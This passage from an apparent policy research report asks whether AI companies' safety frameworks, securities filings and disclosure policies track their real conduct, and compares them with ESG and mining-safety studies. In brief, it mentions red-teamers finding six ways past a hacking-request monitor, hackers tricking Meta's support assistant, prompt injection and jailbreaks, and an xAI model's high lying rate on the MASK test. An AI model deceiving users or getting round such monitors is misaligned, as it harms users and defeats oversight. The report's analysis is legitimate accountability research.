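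Holden Karnofsky had a different reason, the pressure the old policy put on Anthropic's own capability tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky now considers the whole strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast. The comparison is a little awkward for Anthropic, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't change his mind when he heard the sirens.

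Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far it broke Anthropic's promises. Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and expects other companies to follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, keeping the promise could make the world less safe. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the same argument could have been made then. The difference was that Anthropic now had more to lose by keeping the promise. Karnofsky's argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns the quality of the evidence. A developer can remedy a distorted test by weakening the consequence that depends on it, as Anthropic did, or by having someone with nothing to lose from the result run the test.

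Anthropic removed the clause openly and published its reasons, which was better than ignoring it, as xAI had done with its own limit. But the effect was much the same for an observer who had relied on the old promise. Version 3.0 also added new chapters, so it covers more topics than the old policy, even though it dropped the commitment that would have been most burdensome for Anthropic.

### Withdrawn bans on military use

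Several developers have dropped bans on military use from their usage policies or statements of principle. These bans were not part of safety frameworks, but they were short and nearly absolute, so their removal was easy to notice.

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons and said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama terms. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge from its AI principles not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning red lines it had set for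 itself.

On the same day that Google dropped the pledge, one of the few flat prohibitions in its principles, it published a broader version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 added coverage of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Reasonable people disagree on the political question of whether military work makes a company's conduct worse, but these cases show that a developer can give up a clear restriction by publishing little more than a blog post.

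A company's record on one commitment may be a poor guide to how it will treat another. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of competition. That same week, it refused the Pentagon's demand to lift a list of only two prohibitions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

### Harms that no clause covered

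Some of the most serious recorded harms involved no breach of a safety framework. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, cites news reports from January 2026 that xAI's Grok chatbot was producing thousands of "undressed" images an hour. The victims included women and children. X, the social network where Grok posts, faced bans and investigations in several countries, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14.

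xAI had updated its framework only two weeks earlier, on December 30. That version discusses malicious use at length but concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines, following California law, as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sexual images of real people, however many, fall outside the definition.

xAI can hardly have been unaware of the danger. Dataconomy's article from May 2025 mentions a report that Grok would remove clothing from photos of women on request. xAI's model cards list child sexual abuse material among the things that its models should refuse and its filters should block. But the cards report tests of text requests, with no results for image generation. At first X warned that it would act against users who made illegal images. Later it restricted Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing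 clothes.

xAI's broader framework of June 2026 still doesn't list sexual images among its risk domains. Legitimacy theory predicts that companies expand their disclosures after a scandal, and xAI did expand its framework within six months of this one. But it took the new domains from the European code of practice, and none of them addressed the scandal.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families later brought similar claims. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the first case. It has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it has added parental controls. Its Preparedness Framework covers only harms on a far larger scale and leaves the rest to its other policies.

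It would be unfair to call either case a failure of the framework, because neither document promised to prevent these harms.

### When a framework seems to have held

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a stricter set that it had never activated before. Its policy required them for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included filters for dangerous biology questions and tighter protection of the model's weights.

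There is a fairly good case that the clause drove this decision. The policy set out in advance which safeguards Anthropic would need, so staff had time to build them, and the result closely matched the written standard. The filters also blocked some harmless questions, which a company that cared only about sales would rather avoid.

But Anthropic had also changed the standard eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, according to Anthropic's version history, narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised this as a last-minute weakening. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since trusted insiders are very hard to defend against. Still, Anthropic fully complied at release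 partly because it had narrowed the requirement.

OpenAI activated similar protections two months later, when it first treated a system, ChatGPT agent, as High on biological risk. Similar clauses may have led the two companies to act in similar ways. Alternatively, both may have seen the same evidence that models were becoming useful to would-be bioweapon makers, and would have added filters even without the clauses.

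GPT-5.3-Codex is a mixed case. The High rating that led to the dispute over misalignment also triggered safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI applied. It added a two-stage monitor for hacking requests, restricted some users and had outside testers spend 3,526 hours attacking the monitor. The testers found six methods that worked on all their test requests, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI itself decided how good the safeguards had to be, and it concluded that these results need not delay the release because it had other layers of defence and expected to fix the gaps.

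In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos models from general release because of their hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations. This was a larger sacrifice than adding a filter, but it is hard to credit to the framework, because Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer tracked cyberattacks. Its separate compliance document does cover them, but Gallagher reports that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. More likely, Anthropic feared the damage and the blame, and wanted to give defenders a head start. The breadth of its voluntary policy would not have predicted its most cautious release decision that year.

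In these very few cases, companies tended to follow clauses that required them to add something to a release, such as a filter or a monitor. Their record was worse on clauses that would have stopped a release or halted development. xAI ignored one, OpenAI has not said whether it applies one, and Anthropic deleted one.

### Why precise promises produce more breaches

It would be a mistake to count these incidents and rank the companies by the total. The number of breaches on record depends on three things:

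> recorded breaches = promises made × share broken × chance that outsiders notice

Only the middle term measures conduct. Suppose a careful company makes ten precise promises and breaks one, and outsiders notice 90 percent of such breaches. It will average 0.9 recorded breaches. If a careless company makes ten vague promises and breaks five, but outsiders can establish only 10 percent of those breaches, it will average 0.5 and have the better record despite breaking five times as many promises.

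The disputes over releases fit this picture quite well. The more exactly a company had worded its promise, the more outsiders could establish.

| Clause | What would count as a breach | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025: lies on fewer than half of MASK questions | A score of 50 percent or more | A breach, from xAI's own figures |
| OpenAI, 2025: misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models | Large-scale internal use without them | That adequate safeguards were missing, but not beyond dispute that they were due |
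| Google DeepMind, 2025: new assessment after a material increase in performance | No assessment, if the increase was material | When Google published results, but not whether the clause applied |
| xAI, 2026: proceeds only if risks are acceptable | Unclear | Probably nothing |

Breadth also affects how many breaches are recorded. A company that makes more promises has more to break, so all else being equal, a broad and precise framework will produce the most recorded breaches. Extra promises that are vague will add almost none. If broader frameworks have fewer recorded breaches, it could therefore be just because the broadest ones are the vaguest.

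How likely critics are to notice a breach also depends on what the company publishes. They caught xAI because it printed the 71.9 percent in a model card. Had xAI released the model without a card, as it first did with Grok 4, critics would have had no figure to compare with the limit. When Google published no results for Deep Think, Calvin argued that it creates "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks are scrutinized while those that do nothing are not.

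Good conduct is hard to see too, because a company that delays a model for a month to fix a safeguard may never mention it. The frameworks could have prevented many bad releases without anyone outside the companies knowing. The record also leans towards large American developers, because watchdogs read their documents closely, while Mistral and DeepSeek have never published frameworks that they could breach.

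For a fairer comparison, a researcher would list every clause that a release should have triggered, including those nobody complained about, and ask the company for evidence on each. Clauses too vague to check would be listed separately, so that they didn't count as promises kept.

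## Matching recorded AI incidents to the risks companies had disclosed

Critics choose which releases to examine, so the disputes they raise are a skewed sample of how companies behave. An alternative is to start with a large collection of incidents and check whether the company involved had named that kind of risk beforehand. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies. Securities filings are reports that publicly traded companies must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

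Like a safety framework, a securities filing lists risks. Companies must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. Breadth here means the number of kinds of AI harm a company names.

### How the matching works

The incidents come from three public databases and run from January 2016 to September 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to sort the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 risk types, such as toxic content, privacy violations and security vulnerabilities. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

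For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student who had asked for homework help to "please die", which counts as toxic content. In January of that year, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that its AI work might lead to "harmful content". Its next annual report, in February 2025, kept that warning and added one about violating people's rights of publicity, but added nothing new on toxic content. The incident counts as "covered" because Alphabet disclosed this type of risk both before and after it.

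That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet had not named this type of risk, harm to the information ecosystem, in either filing, so the incident counts as "missed".

There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Named before | Named or reported after | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Gemini tells a student to die |
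| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posts an unintelligible image by itself |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems keep collecting data on minors |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | A machine in an Amazon warehouse punctures a can of bear spray, and 24 workers go to hospital |

These total only 1,901 incidents. Another 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and 329 lacked a suitable filing either before or after the incident.

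### Which harms companies name

Companies had disclosed the type of risk before the incident happened in 45 percent of the 1,901 cases, and in half they never disclosed it. They disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, for 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for only 2 percent of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power.

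Allmendinger and colleagues think this is mostly because only some victims can make a company pay. Someone hurt in a car crash can sue the manufacturer, but hardly anyone can sue over a worse-informed public, so investors have less reason to care about that harm. Fraud fits this explanation too. Companies missed 42 percent of fraud incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a platform, such as by running deepfake advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. But the study has no data on what incidents cost, so it can't rule out that companies concealed some harms that mattered to investors.

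The 2 percent also depends on how finely the risk types are divided. Alphabet warned that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", which is too general to count as naming harm to the information ecosystem. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social harms that companies missed fell from 98 to 58 percent, while the share of system failures stayed at 33 percent. When any mention of any AI harm was enough, companies missed 33 percent of social harms and 20 percent of system failures, a much smaller gap.

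Even for covered incidents, the matching disclosure is often very short. One sentence in Alphabet's January 2024 report names six of the 24 risk types, including discrimination, privacy and cybersecurity, with almost no detail on any of them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 covered incidents and found that the matching passage described the harm in 89, but linked it to the same kind of AI system or use in only 46. Tesla, which warns in detail about crashes involving its Autopilot feature, accounted for 26 of those 46. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 passages were that specific.

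Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, or about 1 percent, led companies to revise their disclosures in a way that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved, and companies reported just 33 incidents themselves. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta had told investors in January that its AI projects "may introduce" additional vulnerabilities. Its next report, about two weeks after the attacks began, changed this to "have introduced" and expanded a warning about AI agents, but did not acknowledge the attacks.

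### What a longer list does to the score

A company that names more types of risk will match more incidents, even if it knows nothing about its own products. If it named all 24 types, every incident would count as disclosed. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the risk types among each company's incidents from a given year and counted the matches again, repeating this 1,000 times.

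Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, six of them chatbot errors and four cases of harm to the information ecosystem, and its filing warns only about errors. The six errors match. Shuffling assigns the six "error" labels to random incidents, so six of the ten still match, but on average they include 3.6 of the original errors and 2.4 of the information harms, or 60 percent of each type.

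Shuffling the real data reproduced the overall figure of 45 percent. As in the example, this was almost inevitable, because shuffling changes neither a company's list nor its mix of incidents. The total can change only in less simple cases, such as when a company revises its list during the year. The 45 percent therefore doesn't show that companies foresaw their own incidents. A better test would swap lists of similar length between companies and check whether each company's own list matched its incidents best.

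Shuffling did change which harms matched:

| Share of incidents whose risk type the company had named beforehand | Observed | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

If companies had named risks without regard to the kind of harm, they would have matched 29 percent of social harms instead of 1 percent. The same gap appears within individual companies. Alphabet had previously named the risk type for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social harms. So it seems easier to infer a company's priorities from the risks it omits than from the length of its list, and a company that warned about nearly everything deserves little credit for having warned about a particular incident.

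The timing also suggests that companies added risks to their lists for reasons other than their own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type. Of these, 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. One company had named AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons as a risk by the end of 2022, and 45 percent of companies had done so by the third quarter of 2026.

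### More disclosure and more incidents

The share of companies naming any AI harm in their disclosures grew from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The number of matched incidents also roughly doubled, from about 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 a quarter in the first half of 2026.

ChatGPT's success led companies to put AI into many more products, which created more chances for failures, and probably led journalists to report more of them. It also gave companies' lawyers a reason to add warnings. Incidents and disclosures could therefore rise together even if disclosure does some good, and their rise doesn't show that disclosure causes incidents. To tell whether AI products became safer, researchers would need the number of incidents per user or per mile driven, which the databases don't include.

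The share of incidents that matched no risk the company had disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Part of this fall is automatic, because a longer list of disclosed risks covers more incidents even if the company's conduct hasn't changed.

### From naming a risk to reducing it

The study examines which harms companies name, not whether naming a harm makes it less common. To test that, researchers would have to compare incident rates before and after a company disclosed a risk with rates at similar companies that hadn't disclosed it. Some evidence of this kind exists for other industries. In a study of American mines, for example, injuries fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial reports.

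Some AI companies did act after incidents. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press rather than to what the companies had written in their filings.

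Filings also differ from safety frameworks in ways that limit the comparison. A filing warns investors about what might go wrong, but it doesn't commit the company to running a test or delaying a release. Amazon has published a framework, yet its filings had named the relevant type of AI risk beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents. Many of those 150 incidents involved things that frameworks don't cover, such as injuries to warehouse workers.

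The legal penalties don't do much to encourage breadth either, though they give companies a reason to keep their warnings accurate. Private investors generally can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company takes a bigger legal risk if it describes something as hypothetical after it has already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data.

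Finally, the sample leaves out companies that were private during the period, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose frameworks SaferAI rated highest. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, so the results mostly describe those five companies.

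### Warnings about hacking, before and after official guidance

Researchers have studied cybersecurity warnings in securities filings for much longer, and some have tested whether the warnings forecast breaches.

In *Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009) compared 62 companies that had suffered a publicly reported breach between 1997 and 2008 with 62 randomly chosen companies that hadn't. They collected 77 security warnings from the companies' annual reports, using the last report before each breach for the breached companies. They used software to group the warnings by vocabulary, then used a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by simple rules, to try to identify which warnings had come before a breach.

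It was right about 77 percent of the time. Always guessing "breach" would have been right 56 percent of the time, because 43 of the 77 warnings came from breached companies. Warnings with action words, such as "implement" and "prevent", were less likely to precede a breach than warnings that only listed bad things that could happen, such as "disaster", "failure" and "loss". The journal version, *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (2013), describes the warnings with action words as having "risk-mitigation themes".

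This supports specificity over breadth, since the companies with and without breaches differed in whether they described doing something about the risk. But 77 warnings is a small sample, and Wang, Rees and Kannan chose the number of word groups that gave the fewest errors, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The accuracy was also measured on a sample in which half the companies had suffered a breach, and breaches are normally much rarer. If 20 of every 1,000 companies with security warnings went on to have a breach, then at the reported error rates the model would flag 16 of those 20, along with about 254 of the other 980. The flagged companies would have breaches at three times the average rate, but only 6 percent of them would have one.

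On October 13, 2011, the SEC published guidance on how companies should disclose cybersecurity risks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, compared filings from before and after. Before the guidance, the presence of a cybersecurity warning in a filing was associated with later reported incidents. Afterwards, the association was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have unintentionally encouraged companies to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were.

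This is the closest evidence so far that naming a risk becomes less informative once every company has a reason to do it. An SEC official said that disclosure of cybersecurity incidents and risk management improved after the guidance (SEC, 2023). That may also be true, because filings can become more complete overall while a single warning becomes less useful for telling companies apart. The European code and the American state laws could make the list of domains in AI frameworks less informative in the same way.

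The earlier association was also the opposite of what supporters of broad frameworks would hope for. Companies that named the risk had more incidents, presumably because they knew they were exposed, so even an honest disclosure can be a bad sign.

How much companies wrote about cybersecurity may have stayed informative for longer than whether they included a warning at all. Li and colleagues found that longer cybersecurity warnings were associated with later incidents. Wu (2025), in *Essays on Cybersecurity Risks*, measured how often cybersecurity terms appeared in 70,105 annual reports from 8,727 companies, and found that companies using them more were more likely to have a breach later. Wu also tested terms about inflation, which didn't predict breaches, so the result isn't just due to some companies writing more about every risk. Companies also used more cybersecurity terms after they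 or a competitor had a breach, as legitimacy theory would predict, although this could equally mean that they had learned something.

In a smaller sample of 803 companies, Wu had language models rate how negative the cybersecurity passages were. With two of the models, GPT-4 and finBERT, a more negative tone went with fewer later breaches, the opposite of the pattern for mentions. Wu suggests that companies that write cautiously may also manage the risk more actively. If so, counting mentions of cybersecurity alone would not distinguish companies in more danger from companies taking more care.

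### What AI vendors ask outsiders to report

Vulnerability disclosure policies are more practical than securities filings. Companies use them to tell outside researchers which flaws to report, how to report them and sometimes what the company will pay. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no such policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks specifically.

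Policies that dealt with AI flaws usually accepted reports of technical ones. Of these policies, 90 percent accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71 percent accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Fewer accepted reports of harmful output (45 percent), jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards (27 percent), or false statements that a model makes up (17 percent).

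Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents, up to the end of 2024, that involved 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, which the policies were most likely to exclude. As with the securities filings, the mismatch was in which problems companies had listed. A vendor could list many technical flaws but not the harms that reached the news.

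Some of these exclusions are reasonable. A company can patch a leak of private data but not every false statement a chatbot might make, and paying for each example would be expensive and teach the company little. A company that leaves harmful content out of this policy may also still handle it through a separate channel.

Vendors also tended to clarify their policies on AI flaws only after academics had published on those flaws and incidents had occurred. That makes it hard to predict later incidents from a policy's breadth, because a vendor might have a broad policy as a result of earlier ones. The comparison covers the kinds of problem and their timing, but doesn't test whether vendors with broader policies went on to have fewer incidents.

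## ESG research: do companies that disclose more behave better

ESG disclosure is what companies publish about their environmental, social and governance record, such as how much they pollute, how often their workers get hurt and who oversees management. It is the closest large-sample comparison for safety frameworks because thousands of companies have published ESG reports over several decades. Researchers can also often check those reports against emissions, fines and violations that companies don't grade themselves.

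The best-known results conflict. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Patten, 2002) found that companies that polluted more also wrote more about the environment. Clarkson and colleagues (2008) found the opposite. *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure* (Hummel and Schlick, 2016) scored solid figures separately from vague statements and found both patterns in the same set of companies.

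| Study | Companies | Disclosure | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patten | 131 in the US | Environmental content of 1990 annual reports | Toxic releases in 1988 | Worse polluters disclosed more |
| Clarkson and colleagues | 191 in the five most polluting US industries | Voluntary information in environmental reports and on websites, with most credit for verifiable facts | Toxic releases | Cleaner companies disclosed more |
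| Hummel and Schlick | 195 listed in Europe | 14 environmental and social topics, reporting year 2011 | Eight figures, such as energy use and injury rates | Better performers gave more solid figures, worse ones more vague statements |

Patten controlled for company size and industry, so size doesn't explain the result. According to Cho and colleagues, the pattern was stronger outside the industries best known for pollution. Patten attributed this to companies in cleaner industries normally facing little public pressure, so a bad record exposes them more and they respond by writing more. That fits legitimacy theory, while Clarkson's result fits voluntary disclosure theory.

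### Counting topics and counting figures

Hummel and Schlick's scoring shows how both results could be right. They scored companies on 14 topics that sustainability reports cover, including greenhouse gas emissions, waste, staff turnover and child labour. A company got a high-quality point for a topic if it gave a company-wide figure that met the minimum requirements of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used reporting standard. It got a low-quality point if it wrote anything else about the topic, and no point if it left the topic out.

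A simple count of topics adds the two scores together:

> topics covered = topics with solid figures + topics with only vague statements

Suppose a clean company gives figures on eight topics and vague statements on two, while a dirty one gives figures on three and vague statements on nine. The clean company gives more figures, but the dirty one covers more topics, twelve to ten. If the dirty company had written vaguely about only five topics, the clean one would have covered more, ten to eight. So whether covering more topics goes with better or worse conduct can depend on how much the worse companies pad their reports.

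One weakness in Hummel and Schlick's design is that a topic can earn a high-quality point or a low-quality point, but not both. If every company had covered all 14 topics, its low-quality score would be 14 minus its high-quality score, and the second finding would follow from the first. Companies skip some topics, so the second finding adds some evidence, but probably less than it seems to.

The performance figures also came from the companies themselves, and Hummel and Schlick sometimes had to extrapolate them to the whole company. About two thirds of the companies had paid an outside firm to check their reports, and the results held for those companies and for the rest.

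Even studies that score disclosure carefully don't always find that cleaner companies disclose more. Cho and colleagues describe three other studies that used or closely followed Clarkson's approach. Connors and Gao studied 324 American electric utilities and found that the cleaner ones disclosed more. Ling found the reverse among 74 American companies, as did Clarkson, with different co-authors, among 51 Australian ones. The distinction between figures and vague statements is the best available explanation for the conflicting results, but it doesn't fully explain them.

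### The average over many studies

Cho and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies, giving larger studies more weight. The average correlation between environmental disclosure and environmental performance was 0.013, which is practically zero. The p-value they report implies a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction.

The average of zero probably mixes some positive relationships with some negative ones, because chance doesn't account for about 82 percent of the variation between the studies. Cho and colleagues also report a calculation that attributes all the variation to chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 82 percent figure. Adding seven studies with incomplete data, on the assumption that their results were barely significant, didn't change the conclusion.

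The average also stayed near zero as newer studies came in. Cho and colleagues find this striking, because governments had tightened environmental rules and reporting guidelines had improved. The sixteen studies provide no evidence that longer reports became more informative over time, though they come from different countries and decades and so can't show that the rules failed.

In a larger meta-analysis, *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Doan and Sassen (2020) combined 251 results from 62 studies and found a weak negative association, meaning that dirtier companies disclosed slightly more. They also found that the way researchers measured disclosure and performance affected the results. Cho and colleagues had found no such effect, but they had only a quarter as many studies and so were much less likely to detect one.

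Investors could therefore learn almost nothing about how much a company polluted from how much it wrote about the environment.

### A broad pledge checked against violations

Safety frameworks contain promises, while environmental reports mostly describe the past, so a closer comparison is the statement the Business Roundtable published in August 2019. The Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives of large American companies. The 181 executives who first signed the statement committed their companies to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities as well as shareholders. The pledge was very broad, and critics complained that it was too vague to check.

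Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies on penalties from 2018 and 2020 of more than $5,000 for breaking federal laws. They weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in market value, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects.

| Type of violation | How much likelier signatories were to have one in a given year |
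|---|---|
| Any | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental | 10.8 percentage points |

These gaps are large, given that about 54 percent of companies in the weighted sample had at least one violation in a given year. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent more on lobbying, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no clear difference in major labour lawsuits, financial misconduct, board independence or executives' pay.

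The gap in violations didn't shrink after the companies signed. Signatories' total emissions fell somewhat relative to their peers', but their emissions per dollar of revenue didn't, so the fall may have come from lower production.

The size of the gap is less convincing evidence than the lack of improvement. A company with more factories and warehouses gives inspectors more to find, and the weighting can't fully correct for that if two companies with the same market value have different numbers of sites. This is less likely to explain the lack of improvement, because a company's number of sites probably didn't change much in two years. But two years is a short time for a company to change its behavior, and the pandemic disrupted both 2020 and 2021.

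*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same pledge. It argues that signing is a credible signal, because an executive who doesn't share the statement's values is more likely to act against them later and be publicly shamed. In its data, signatories had higher ESG scores from the data company Refinitiv in 2019, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities later improved. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

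The disagreement is largely about what counts as conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores from Refinitiv and another agency. But they cite several studies, including one of their own, in which such scores rose with the amount a company disclosed. In their own study, the scores did not correlate with violations or emissions. If signatories publish more about themselves, they could score higher without behaving better.

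That objection doesn't apply to the Russian withdrawals, which are actions and not ratings. They count in the signatories' favour, though the difference was small. Leaving Russia was also easy for customers and journalists to see, unlike most breaches of workplace safety rules. A public pledge may have more influence on choices that the public will notice.

### More information, more disagreement

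Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. One might expect the opposite if ESG scores partly reward disclosure.

The result held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. It also held when new laws forced some companies to disclose more, and the researchers compared the change in disagreement about those companies with the change for others. The result therefore doesn't arise only because complicated companies both disclose more and are harder to rate.

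The published version of *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* reports that ESG rating agencies disagree more about outcomes than about policies. Two raters can agree that a company has a safety policy, but once the company publishes its injury rate, they may disagree about whether three injuries per thousand workers is a good result for a business that runs both offices and quarries.

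Agreement between raters is therefore a poor test of a rating. Raters who only check which policies a company has will agree with each other, but they may all be wrong about its conduct. Serafeim writes in *ESG*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that most ESG measurement has historically covered companies' activities and not their outcomes. This suggests that much of the agreement between raters has been about activities, which is less useful than agreement about outcomes.

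### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Corporate emissions targets are far more specific than the Business Roundtable's pledge. A typical target gives a percentage and a year, so anyone with the company's emissions figures can tell whether the company met it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020.

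| What happened to the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company met it | 633 | 60.8% |
| The company missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| The company stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

The Finnish airline Finnair is in the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived. The airline had instead set two new goals, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

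Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data to work out the results for some of the companies that stopped reporting, and 63 percent of those would have missed their targets. If the same rate held for all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 290 companies in total would have failed, or 28 percent of the sample instead of 8.5 percent.

Not all of the 320 companies were hiding something, since some replaced their target with a more ambitious one. As a group, the 320 cut their emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Only 15 percent dropped their target in 2020, so the pandemic can't explain most of the dropped targets.

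Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. Announcing the target, however, had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings. A careless company could therefore improve its reputation by announcing a target and expect almost no penalty for missing it, so even a precise target does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

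Hardly anyone noticed the failures, which explains the lack of consequences. The press covered only 3 of the 88, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Two of the companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had their failures mentioned in a headline. Over the following two weeks or so, their shares did about 6 and 4 percent worse than expected, respectively, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines caused any of this, but if they did, investors punished companies that admitted failing and not those that kept quiet.

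Laws requiring environmental disclosure didn't clearly keep companies from abandoning their targets. In countries with such laws, 34 percent of companies stopped reporting on their targets, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in those countries may drop targets because they would face more pressure if they openly missed them. They also acknowledge that companies elsewhere may have reported successes that were less real.

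### When mines had to report their safety records

Disclosure can change conduct under the right conditions. The best evidence is the mining study by Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017), which Allmendinger and colleagues cite. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The study compared those mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC, which the rule didn't affect. Injuries and inspectors' safety citations both fell at the mines the rule covered, relative to the others.

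Comparing the two groups of mines gives much stronger evidence than a correlation between disclosure and performance. If new equipment or a weaker coal market had made all mines safer, injuries would have fallen in both groups. Mines report their own injuries, so some of the fall could be underreporting, but this wouldn't affect the citations, which inspectors write.

The government had already published the same safety records before the law. The rule only put them in a document that investors read and executives sign, and that seems to have been enough to make some owners act.

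A mine owner must report its injury count even in a bad year, and can't replace it with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. Every owner must report the same things, so readers can compare owners. The count also measures harm directly, unlike a list of topics that a company chooses to discuss.

Making companies publish a figure doesn't always change how they behave, though. Serafeim points out that disclosing executives' pay seems to have done little to curb it. Few executives are embarrassed by high pay the way a mine owner would be by standing out for injuries.

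### What carries over to AI developers

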